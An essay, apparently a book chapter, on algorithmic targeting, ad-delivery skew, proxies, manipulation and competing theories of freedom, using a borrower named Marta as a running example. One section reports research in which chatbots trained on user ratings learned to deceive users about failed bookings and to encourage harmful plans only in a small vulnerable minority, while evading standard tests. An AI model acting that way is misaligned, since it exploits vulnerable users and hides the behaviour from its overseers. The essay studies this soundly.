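Consequence-invariant training addresses exploitation but doesn't prevent a forecast from steering people the first time someone acts on it. The hospital that withdrew radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours used a model built from old records, and nothing rewarded that model for the deaths that followed. The check before release would have helped only if the model had captured the fact that those patients were the ones who benefited from treatment, and if someone had listed their dying sooner among the harms to ask about.

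## Being singled out when nobody chose a target

When the hospital reserved radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, it harmed those with fast-growing tumours. Nobody there wanted to hurt them, yet it seems natural to say that the hospital singled them out. People use the word "targeting" for at least three things, and a case can involve one of them without the others.

Managers who charge everyone in one district more are deliberately targeting that district. In *selection by score*, people set a rule and a system works out whom the rule applies to, as when the lender's model puts Marta among the high scorers. An *uneven effect* falls more heavily on a group that neither the managers nor the score refers to. If recent immigrants have usually spent less time in their jobs, they will pay higher rates on average, even though the lender never asks where its applicants come from.

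| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | Did a person pick these people, or this group, as the ones to treat? |
| Selection by score | Would the same person get different treatment if only her score changed? |
| Uneven effect | Does the group fare differently although neither the rule nor the score refers to it? |

Marta's case passes the second test. If a clerk mixed up two files and gave her the neighbour's score, she would pay the neighbour's rate. It passes the first test only if "people with high scores" is a group that the managers picked. They wrote the rule without knowing who would score high, whereas managers who raise rates in one district have a particular set of people in mind.

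A manager could also base rates on job tenure in order to keep immigrants away. The rates might be the same as the invented lender's, but this manager would be targeting immigrants deliberately. Figures on who pays what can therefore show an uneven effect, but not whether anyone intended it.

### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

Online advertising has produced some of the best evidence on this, because researchers can buy advertisements like anyone else and see who receives them. The advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time a user opens a page, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the auctions at Meta, the owner of Facebook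 and Instagram:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The estimated action rate is a forecast of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The ad with the highest total value wins. The ads a woman sees therefore depend on a forecast about her and on how much other advertisers will pay for her attention.

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for a website about STEM careers. They set the audience to all adults, but Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more showings than women.

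Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at a rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, so Facebook's software probably hadn't learned that women were less interested. Women were also more active on Facebook than men, so lower use doesn't explain why the ad reached fewer of them. Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether the software had picked up each country's prejudices by comparing the results with World Bank figures on women's education, employment and legal equality. They found no significant link between those figures and the gap in how many men and women the ad reached.

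The remaining explanation was that ads cost more to show to women. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click to reach women, and the difference was largest for women between 25 and 44. The careers website had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women. Advertisers may bid more for women because women who click on ads are more likely than men who click to put something in their basket, as data from one online retailer showed.

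This evidence is indirect. The website paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents each. That could be because it lost the expensive auctions and paid only for the cheap ones, but Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't observe the auctions. They call their explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive". They repeated the test in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and men received more showings on all three. The gap was largest on Instagram, with 9,595 showings to men and 1,560 to women. Men also clicked more often there, so the forecasts may have added to the effect of price.

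The careers website didn't target men, and if the price explanation is right, Facebook's software could have produced the uneven effect on women without targeting men either. Deliberate targeting by other companies may have caused that effect. The retailer in the study ran separate campaigns for men and women of particular ages, as any shop may do, and competition of this kind raises the price of advertising to the women whom everyone wants to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the platform's code would probably not have alerted anyone to the effect, because readers would have seen only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

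### The same audience, but different viewers

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50 to test how budget affects who sees it. Men made up over 55% of the people it reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

The researchers then kept the budget and audience settings the same and changed the ad. An ad for bodybuilding went to an audience over 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics to an audience over 90% female. The picture affected who saw the ad far more than the headline or text did. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking about as often as before.

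This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures itself, before users reacted to them. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures that were 98% transparent. A person saw a white square, but the image file contained a picture of something stereotypically male or female. When the researchers targeted all adults in the United States, the invisible "male" pictures still reached an audience with a clearly higher share of men than the invisible "female" ones. Since no user could tell the squares apart, users' responses couldn't explain the difference.

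Finally, they advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so they used public voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, then inferred each viewer's race from their location. About a tenth of the showings went to people outside these areas, whose race they couldn't infer. The ads for lumber work reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. The audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% to over 72% Black.

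All the job ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and aimed at the same people, so they faced the same competitors. Prices alone therefore can't explain why the lumber ads and the janitor ads reached such different audiences. The content of the ads made the difference, presumably because the system used it to forecast who would respond. The findings concern these particular ads, and Ali and colleagues don't claim to know how often real employers' ads are skewed this way.

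An individual user seems to be selected by score. A woman in the advertiser's audience may not see the lumber ad because the platform predicts she will ignore it, and she would see it if her predicted interest were higher. If the prediction doesn't use gender, the effect on women as a group is uneven delivery. If it does, the score refers to them directly. Outsiders can't tell which is the case because they can see who was shown the ad but not the inputs to the prediction.

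### How a proxy works

A model can sort people by gender or race without any record of either. It can do this through *proxies*, which are variables that predict an outcome partly because they stand in for group membership.

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women, and that 3% of the men and 1% of the women would click on an ad for lumber work. The model has no data on gender, but it knows who follows a certain football page, which 80% of the men and 20% of the women do. Suppose also that following the page tells us nothing further. Men who follow it click exactly as often as men who don't, and the same goes for women. Followers as a whole then click at a rate of

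0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%,

while the rate for everyone else is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%.

A model trained to predict clicks will learn that followers are more likely to click. If the platform shows the ad only to them, 80% of the viewers will be men. Nobody has mentioned gender, and the model's forecasts are correct.

An analyst can test whether a variable is a proxy by comparing people within the same group. In this example, the difference between followers and others disappears when she looks at men and women separately, so the page was only a stand-in for gender. If male followers clicked more often than other men, following the page would also help predict clicks beyond what gender predicts. Many real variables probably act as proxies and also carry other useful information. Marta's short time in her job helps the lender judge how secure her income is, and it may also partly reveal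 that she came to the country recently.

Deleting the football page from the data might achieve little, because the model could recover much the same information from the music people like or the shops they visit. The analyst also needs to know who belongs to which group to make the comparison. An organisation that refuses to record gender, perhaps with good intentions, can't check its own model for proxies in this way.

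Some proxies seem harmless. Ali and colleagues also advertised lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 80% white for country music, 13% white for hip-hop and 45% white for a general list. They accept that this could be seen as the platform's relevance predictions working as intended, if tastes really differ that much. The same method is harder to accept when it determines who hears about a job.

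### Correcting a skew

Meta now corrects the delivery of some ads, under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. Its *Variance Reduction System* compares the people who have seen an ad with the wider audience that could have seen it. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares. If men make up 50% of the possible audience and 40% of the actual one, and women 50% and 60%, the variance is

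½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1,

which means that a tenth of the showings would have to go to men instead of women. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users.

The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives a list of numbers summarizing the user, along with the latest variance, and has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the gap. It never receives any individual's race or gender, so the correction must rely on proxies, just as a skewed forecast can. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system works, the effect is the same as using the demographic variables directly.

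Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction from the outside with 36 pairs of identical ads. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and left the other undeclared. In all 18 pairs in which they measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the correction brought it below 5%. They couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads, which almost guarantees that those ads look close to it. But the audiences clearly changed. Black users made up 60–65% of the viewers of an uncorrected ad for a hair product and about 43–44% when it ran as a housing ad.

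Meta has voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad to be a job or credit ad, Black users still made up 55–60% of its viewers, and the variance stayed above 10%.

Across all 36 pairs, the corrected ads reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, fewer people in both groups saw it after the correction. A system can therefore narrow the gap between two groups without helping either. Counting showings instead of people can also hide unequal reach, since showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero.

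*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a real Google Search campaign in which a US state agency advertised advice and grants for people starting a business. Women were under-represented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google showed the ads disproportionately to users it had labelled male. The likely causes are forecasts of relevance and competition for certain users, identified earlier by Lambrecht and Tucker and by Ali and colleagues, along with real differences in how often groups respond.

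The agency could have run separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. But Google has no gender label for some users, and advertisers can't target these "unknown" users directly. They may be more likely to be non-binary, or to be poor and so leave fewer traces online. Corpus and Koenecke designed a budget split that included them. It reduced the skew and cost less than more detailed targeting would have.

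The agency had to start targeting ads by gender to undo an uneven effect that nobody had intended. An advertiser who refuses on principle to consider gender may therefore leave such an effect in place. But the remedy relies on Google's guesses about people's gender, which are sometimes wrong and which users never agreed to.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

In the advertising studies, some people miss an opportunity because of a forecast about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes something closer to what people fear from "targeting". Chatbots trained to get good ratings from users learned to behave harmfully towards the few users who rated such behaviour highly.

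The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users, all played by other language models, who could give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then adjusted it to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the others.

In each conversation, the user wanted support for a harmful plan (such as returning to drugs), asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something risky, or raised a political question. When every user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of dangerous choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

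Most real people would presumably not approve of a chatbot encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy conversations "gameable". Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

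To see why such a small minority can matter, suppose that 70% of independent users approve of a cautious reply and 10% approve of an encouraging one, while 20% of dependent users approve of the cautious reply and 90% approve of the encouraging one.

| Policy | Average approval if 2% of users are dependent |
|---|---|
| Caution everyone | 69.0% |
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Caution independent users and encourage dependent ones | 70.4% |

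Encouraging everyone would badly hurt the ratings. But treating the two groups differently scores best, however small the minority is, as long as the model can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues found the same result when they left out the note labelling users "gullible", so other cues in the text must have served as proxies.

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this had little effect on the behaviour. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Common tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model trained with 2% gameable users, because those tests contain little that would trigger the behaviour.

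Larger models, from Google's Gemma-2 family, also learned harmful behaviour from user ratings. The study's main weakness is that no real people took part, and the researchers themselves call the ratings in one setting unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people checking their answers. A case from ordinary use followed in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. Neither case shows a model singling out a vulnerable minority, the most worrying behaviour in the simulation.

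Of the three senses of targeting, selection by score fits these chatbots best, although the "score" is only a pattern inside the network. The trained model's advice changed when the researchers gave it two almost identical prompts that differed in the user's character traits. Its replies depended on signs of the weakness that made dependent users easy to exploit, so this was more than an uneven effect. It wasn't deliberate targeting by a person either, because nobody told the model to treat those users badly.

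Training rewarded the chatbot for how its replies affected dependent users. In the terms used earlier for predictors, the chatbot exploits its influence, while the lender's model only tracks the data.

That still doesn't establish intent. When Williams and colleagues let one model write out its reasoning before replying, it often wrote that it should mislead the user, almost always claiming that this was for the user's own good. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether this shows an intention to manipulate. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they suggest that training had taught this one to justify whatever earned high ratings.

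### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Most people would probably call this chatbot manipulative whatever its intentions, but some philosophers would disagree. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think manipulation is wrong because it's hidden. Someone who tries to persuade me gives me something to think about, and someone who threatens me at least lets me see what they're doing, but a manipulator gets me to act for reasons I don't recognise as theirs.

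The chatbot meets most of this definition. It exploits a weakness, and the user doesn't know that another person would have received different advice. But it's doubtful that the model intends anything, and its developers may have only wanted to satisfy users.

The main objection to this account is that manipulation need not be secret. A man who sulks openly until his partner cancels a trip is manipulating her, even though she can see what he's doing. Klenk makes this objection in *(Online) Manipulation* and argues that anyone who accepts it needs another way to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence.

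Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator chooses whatever method works and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons for acting. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the older word made people think of laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They choose a story because it signals their membership, regardless of whether it gives anyone a reason to believe something.

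This account suits automated systems better, since indifference doesn't require a wish to deceive. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a related post, mentions recommender systems and generative AI in its discussion of influence that is neither intended nor accidental. The chatbot's training favoured whatever reply earned approval, whether the approval was for good advice or for flattery.

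But much ordinary influence is also indifferent to reasons. A café may play slow music so that customers stay longer, and a job applicant may wear a suit because interviewers like suits. If both are manipulation, then manipulation is common and often harmless, and calling the chatbot manipulative is a much weaker criticism. Klenk could accept this and explain separately when manipulation is wrong. It is also unclear who is indifferent in the chatbot's case. A program that can't care about anyone's reasons isn't indifferent in the way a person is, so the charge may instead be against the company that chose ratings as the measure of success.

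In "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp and colleagues discuss three plausible claims that can't all be true: some machines manipulate people, manipulation requires intention, and these machines have no intentions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition supports the second claim, so anyone who accepts that definition must either attribute intentions to the machine or say that the people behind it do the manipulating. The alternative is to reject the second claim and allow that a machine can manipulate without intending to.

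The obvious worry about dropping the intention requirement is that too many things would count as manipulating us. Sunshine makes people buy ice cream without giving them a reason to, but nobody thinks the weather is manipulative. A defender could answer that the sun doesn't shine because people buy ice cream, whereas the chatbot encourages dependent users because encouraging replies earned approval from similar users. This answer replaces intention with a history of selection, much as Butlin does for goals.

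It also separates the cases in this section. The chatbot would count as manipulative, at least if real users responded as the simulated ones did. The careers ad would not, since nothing selected its delivery for an effect on how women decide. Marta's lender would not be manipulating her either, as long as it only refits its model to last year's loans. If it ran several versions and kept the one whose borrowers were easiest to predict, that would be manipulation if the version won by changing how its borrowers made decisions, but not if it won only by leaving them too little money to pay.

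## Whether an unintended obstacle limits freedom

A borrower who cannot afford her interest rate has lost options, whether or not anyone manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about whether she has also lost freedom. Much of the disagreement is about whether losing options reduces freedom only if someone intended the loss.

Suppose that Marta, after her default, applies to rent a flat and doesn't get it. In the first version, the landlord dislikes her accent and turns her down. In the second, he has nothing against her, but a screening company scores her as a risk and he follows the score. In the third, a flood closes the building the day before she is due to sign the lease.

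### Inability and interference

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, gives the best-known argument that only people can limit freedom. He observes that not every inability is a lack of freedom. Someone who can't jump ten feet into the air, or can't read because he is blind, isn't enslaved or coerced. Berlin argues that a person lacks political liberty only if other human beings prevent him from doing something, and that coercion implies deliberate interference. It follows that the hostile landlord reduces Marta's liberty but the flood doesn't. The score seems to be like the flood, since nobody set out to keep her from renting a home.

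In *What is political liberty?*, Berlin connects the last premise with his view that politics deals with the deliberate arrangements people make about how far they may interfere with one another. On this view, natural obstacles aren't usually matters of political principle.

The argument is weakest where it moves from obstacles that people make to obstacles that they make on purpose. Berlin seems unsure of this step when he discusses poverty. He finds it very plausible that a man too poor to buy a loaf of bread is as little free to have it as if the law forbade it, but he would call this a loss of freedom only if he believed that other people's arrangements kept the man poor. His test is the part others play in frustrating the man's wishes, "directly or indirectly, with or without the intention of doing so". By this standard, the score could limit Marta's freedom, because people built it,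 sold it and chose to rely on it, even if none of them was thinking of her.

Berlin adds that whether poverty is a lack of freedom therefore depends on a theory of what causes it. The same is true of a low score. If Marta's file shows only that she is careless with money, her case resembles the blind man's. If it shows the effect of the high rate the lender charged her, other people helped create the obstacle.

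### Why Hayek thinks that markets don't coerce

Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, defines freedom as the absence of coercion by other people. A climber who has fallen into a crevasse and can't get out is "unfree" only in a figurative sense. Some obstacles created by people don't limit freedom either. Someone who borrows the library book I wanted has frustrated my plans without coercing me. To coerce me, they must threaten me with harm and intend the threat to make me act in a certain way. I still choose, but they have arranged the alternatives so that the one least painful to me serves their ends.

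Under this definition, the unplanned results of a market don't coerce anyone, because wages and prices come out of many people's decisions, hardly any of which aim to make a particular worker do a particular thing. Hayek accepts that a man isn't coerced even if the threat of starvation drives him to take a distasteful job at a very low wage from the only employer who will have him. As long as no one caused his predicament in order to make him serve their purposes, its effect on his freedom is no different from that of a fire or a flood.

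On Hayek's definition of coercion, none of Marta's three refusals coerces her. Even the hostile landlord only withholds a benefit, and he wants nothing from her except that she go away. Berlin and Hayek therefore disagree about his refusal, the one case that looked easy, because Berlin asks whether someone deliberately obstructed her and Hayek asks whether someone tried to use her.

Hayek allows that withholding something people can't live without can be coercion. In his example, settlers in a desert rely on two springs. When one dries up, the owner of the other can make them do whatever he demands. A famous painter who charges an enormous fee doesn't coerce his customers, because they can do without a portrait.

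The historian Ronald Hamowy objected that this makes coercion depend on how badly someone wants a thing. *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom* gives the example of a guest who cares a great deal about social prestige and is invited on condition that he washes all the host's silver and china. This looks like an ordinary contract, but it would be coercive on Hayek's terms. Hayek replied in *Freedom and Coercion* that his book was mainly concerned with a society with as little coercion as possible, not with the definition. His reply leaves Marta's case open, because a home is more like water than like a portrait, but one particular flat may not be.

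### Neglect, indifference and property

Brookes (2024), in *On Freedom and Constraints*, sorts accounts of freedom by how someone must be connected with an obstacle for it to limit freedom. Some require that someone intended the obstacle, others that someone is morally responsible for it, and others only that someone caused it. Brookes thinks the existing accounts are too narrow.

Miller (1983), in *Constraints on freedom*, defends the second kind of account. An obstacle limits a person's freedom if someone is morally responsible for it, and people can be responsible for what they neglect as well as for what they do. A man might be trapped in his office when the wind blows the door shut. If a caretaker whose job is to check the rooms every evening goes drinking instead, the man is unfree for the rest of the night, although the caretaker never touched the door. Being responsible here means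 owing an explanation, which may be a good one. A prison guard who lawfully locks up a burglar is responsible for the burglar's unfreedom and may have done nothing wrong.

Miller's test can distinguish the three refusals more finely than Berlin's. The landlord is responsible for acting on his dislike. In the second case, someone is responsible for the score if they had a duty to check it, for example if the screening company knew that its files often confused people with similar names and did nothing. Even the flood could limit Marta's freedom if the city had let the drains fill with rubbish for years.

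The drawback of this view is that nobody can say who is free without first settling what people owe each other. For example, people who disagree about whether landlords owe strangers a fair chance at housing will also disagree about whether the second case involves neglect.

Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, agrees with Berlin that intentional restrictions are disrespectful because they show ill will, but argues that restrictions that come from indifference are disrespectful too. An account that ties freedom to respect should therefore count both as limits on freedom. A landlord who follows a score without caring whether it is accurate treats Marta as not worth the trouble of checking. This argument doesn't cover a landlord who tests the score carefully, hears her out and still gets it wrong, because he seems to show her no disrespect even though she loses the same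 flat.

G. A. Cohen attacked the distinction between poverty and interference more directly in his lecture *Freedom and Money*. A woman wants to visit her sister in Glasgow and can't afford the train. If she boards without a ticket, the conductor will put her off. Her lack of money therefore exposes her to interference from other people that money would prevent, rather than just leaving her without the means to use a freedom she already has. On Cohen's account, private property distributes freedom and unfreedom, because the state uses force to keep non-owners away from what others own.

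Cohen's reasoning applies to a score almost unchanged. If Marta moves into the empty flat without a lease, the landlord will call the police, who will deliberately remove her. Nobody aimed the score at her, but it determines whether she will face this interference. A defender of Berlin can reply, as John Rawls did about poverty, that a lack of means reduces what someone's liberty is worth to them without reducing the liberty itself. That reply is more convincing for things nobody has to guard, such as the ability to read, than for a locked flat.

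Two broader accounts don't require anyone to be responsible for the obstacle. For Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, a person is unfree to do something if another person's actions make it impossible, whatever the other person knew or wanted. On this account, the score limits freedom whenever it causes a refusal, but the flood still doesn't. The broadest account counts any loss of options as a loss of freedom, whatever the cause. Hayek attributes a similar view to the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that "liberty is power, effective power to do specific things".

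The broadest account fits how the three refusals affect Marta's plans, since each leaves her needing somewhere to sleep. But it also counts illness, gravity and bad weather as losses of freedom, so "you have made me less free" is no longer a complaint against anybody. Hayek also objects that it confuses how many options a person has with whether she or someone else chooses among them. A courtier who lives in luxury at his prince's command may be less free than a poor peasant.

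### The power to interfere

Philip Pettit's republican theory, set out in *Republicanism* in 1997, starts from the power to create an obstacle, whereas all these other accounts start from an obstacle that has actually appeared. A slave whose kind master never gives him an unwelcome order is still unfree, because he does as he likes only while the master remains in a good mood. Pettit calls this *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests and opinions.

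Berlin would describe the kind master differently, because he takes liberty to be the size of the area in which people can act, whoever controls it. He thinks a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of liberty. Pettit would reply that the subjects must constantly watch the despot's mood.

On the republican account, the refusal matters less than Marta's position before it. If the landlord owns the only flats she can afford and may turn people away for any reason, he dominates her even if he likes her accent and rents to her. He has little power over her if fifty other landlords would gladly have her, and his dislike is then merely unpleasant.

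Pettit insists that the dominating party must be an agent, which can be a person, a company or a group, but not just a system or a network. Interference has to be at least roughly intentional, or the theory would lose the distinction between protecting people from one another and protecting them from bad luck. So neither the flood nor a formula dominates anyone. The second version involves domination only if somebody has power over the formula. The screening company may be free to change its rule without consulting anyone, and the landlord may be free to ignore the score for applicants he likes. Either could dominate Marta, even without having heard of her.

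Critics reply that people can be at the mercy of an arrangement that nobody controls. In *Responsibility for Justice*, Iris Marion Young gives the example of Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She finds another flat with a rent she can afford, but she can't afford the deposit of three months' rent. She and her children face homelessness, although the people she has dealt with have followed the rules and treated her decently. Young calls this a structural injustice, which puts people under threat of domination. In *Marx's Inferno*, William Clare Roberts goes further and reads Marx as saying that the market dominates everybody who depends on it, including employers, because none of them can ignore its prices.

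Pettit can accept most of Sandy's story. He can say that structure matters a great deal, because housing shortages and deposit rules put landlords in a position to dominate, but that agents do the dominating. The two sides disagree about a case in which no agent has any discretion left. Suppose that every landlord follows the score because insurers won't cover those who don't, that the insurers rely on the loss figures, and that the loss figures come from past tenants. The landlords and insurers can all truthfully say that they had no choice. Roberts's Marx would still call Marta dominated. Pettit would have to say that she is badly off and that the state ought to do something about it, but that nobody dominates her.

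| What limits freedom | Landlord's dislike | Risk score | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate obstruction | Yes | No, if nobody meant to exclude her | No |
| Being made to serve someone's ends | Only if he uses her need to control her | No | No |
| An obstacle someone is responsible for | Yes | If someone failed in a duty to prevent it | Only if someone neglected a duty |
| Other people's force, ready for use if she moves in | Yes | Yes | No |
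| Any loss of an option | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent's unchecked power over her | If she depends on him | If someone controls the rule or its use | No |

The accounts give more different answers about the score than about any other refusal, and most of the qualified answers in its column depend on facts about the people behind it. To judge whether the score limits Marta's freedom, it therefore helps to know who can change the rule, who was supposed to check it and where else she can go.

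### One score at many doors

Hayek argued that most people in a modern economy are protected from coercion because no single agent controls everything they need. On his view, a person without property is still protected as long as many different people could house or employ her. A score that all of them use can undermine this protection even if ownership doesn't change.

Suppose that ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If they all use the same screen with the same cut-off, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so the chance is 1 in 2. Other arrangements give a chance between these two.

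| Different screens among the ten employers | Applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

In every row, each employer rejects the same number of people as before, and the average applicant receives five rejections. An inspector who checked each employer separately would find no difference.

A shared screening program can make fewer errors than the recruiters it replaces and still leave more people rejected everywhere they apply. Suppose that ten recruiters each wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants, independently of one another. All ten will reject about 6 in a million suitable applicants. If the recruiters all switch to one program that wrongly rejects only 10%, all ten will reject the same 100,000 in a million.

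In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a model that rejects someone because of an accidental pattern in its data does not necessarily wrong her by being arbitrary. Human employers also use some arbitrary criteria, and an applicant rejected by one employer can try the next. The moral problem begins when one system replaces thousands of people who would have made different mistakes. It can then exclude the same person from a large part of working life or from borrowing money. A system can do this and still pass the usual tests of fairness between groups, because those tests compare averages and the excluded people may come from every group.

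This argument requires evidence that separate organisations fail the same people more often than they otherwise would. Nobody has to intend the exclusion, and it doesn't quite have to count as unfreedom in Berlin's sense.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Picking on the Same Person*, also in 2022. They divide the share of people who get a bad result from every system by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the ten employers with one screen, the ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/1,024, or 512. In tests on standard research datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same individuals more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for social groups. Results for systems built on the same large pre-trained model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model.

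In 2023 Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial systems for labelling text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, every available system mislabelled some of the same inputs, and there were more of these shared failures than chance would explain. When one company improved its product, the improvement mostly helped people whom a competing product already served correctly. People whom every system had mislabelled usually remained mislabelled by all of them. In a further study of skin disease, the models' shared failures showed a racial disparity that the doctors' judgments did not.

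Buying systems from different companies may give less protection than the table above suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, partly on screening CVs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

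These are measurements of software, and a mislabelled photograph does less harm than a lost job. Evidence from real hiring is harder to collect, because an outsider seldom knows where someone applied, how each employer screened applicants and why each one rejected them. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using its system and got none of them. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Repeated rejections don't by themselves show that one score caused them, since employers can reject the same person for different reasons.

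Independence is also an unrealistic standard of comparison. Every delivery company will reject a driver without a licence, whether a person or a program reads the form, and nobody thinks the companies should disagree more. The harm comes from repeated mistakes and accidents, so it is more useful to compare the people a shared system shuts out with those whom separate human judges would have shut out.

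To stop a monopolist from coercing people, Hayek would require the monopolist to treat all customers alike. This remedy would do little here, because a shared score already treats everyone with the same file alike wherever it is used. Hayek would not call the score coercive, because it lacks the monopolist's intention, but it can leave Marta with as few alternatives as the settlers at the spring.

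### Nobody to persuade

When a person refuses Marta, she can usually respond to the reason. If the landlord thinks she will be noisy, she can bring a letter from her old neighbours. If he dislikes foreigners, she can at least say what he did wrong, and friends, a newspaper or a court can judge whether he did it.

A score is harder for her to challenge because it involves no hostile motive to expose and no accusation to disprove. It reflects how past tenants with similar files behaved, and she can't deny that some of them stopped paying. The clerk who tells her the result may have no authority to change it, and the analysts who could change the formula don't meet applicants. She may have a legal right to an explanation, but an explanation doesn't give her someone to persuade.

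The rule may also change after she has acted on it. Suppose she stays in a job she dislikes for a year because she has heard that job tenure counts. If the company then refits its formula to newer data, tenure may count for less. Her score can fall while her circumstances stay the same, only because other people with files like hers defaulted.

Tafani (2024), in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, argues that sorting people by patterns in data is incompatible with the rule of law, because citizens should be able to foresee, at least in principle, how the authorities will treat them. Such a system may label someone a suspect because of a trait she couldn't have known was relevant, and nobody can tell her afterwards which one. Tafani concludes that these systems should be banned. The argument is strongest for courts, schools and the police. It is weaker for private landlords, because they never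 offered the certainty of law and most are less predictable than a formula with a dozen published weights would be.

Donoghue argues in *Freedom under algorithms* that being able to foresee the results of one's choices is part of being free. He imagines a woman who wants to eat healthily and orders salad, but the kitchen sends out dishes unrelated to the orders. She can still choose, but her choices no longer help her live as she wants, so Donoghue says they aren't fully free. His account, which draws on feminist theories of freedom, counts only social obstacles as limits on freedom, but it doesn't require that anyone intend them.

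Donoghue's evidence comes from interviews in Britain with trade unionists and with couriers whose work an app assigns and pays for. They told him that the app had cut off colleagues "for no reason" or refused them jobs they expected to get. The app's decisions seem random to the people who receive them, though Donoghue doesn't claim that the software acts at random. Drivers complain in the same way about fares that change with demand, and a British drivers' union is campaigning for a fixed rate of £2.50 per mile plus 50p per minute so that its members can predict their daily earnings.

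The uncertainty changes what people dare to do. Uber's drivers have the right to turn down a passenger who seems dangerous, and the company's stated policy is not to penalise them for doing so. Donoghue cites research in which drivers took such passengers anyway because they feared losing their accounts. The right gives drivers little protection if they are afraid to use it, even if the fear is mistaken.

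He also cites a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers by the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of them, and two out of three had lost access to their accounts at some time, temporarily or permanently. Of those who had lost access, 18% said they had lost their car afterwards and 12% their home. The figures show how much can depend on one account, but they may overstate how common these experiences are, because both organisations campaign for drivers and drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

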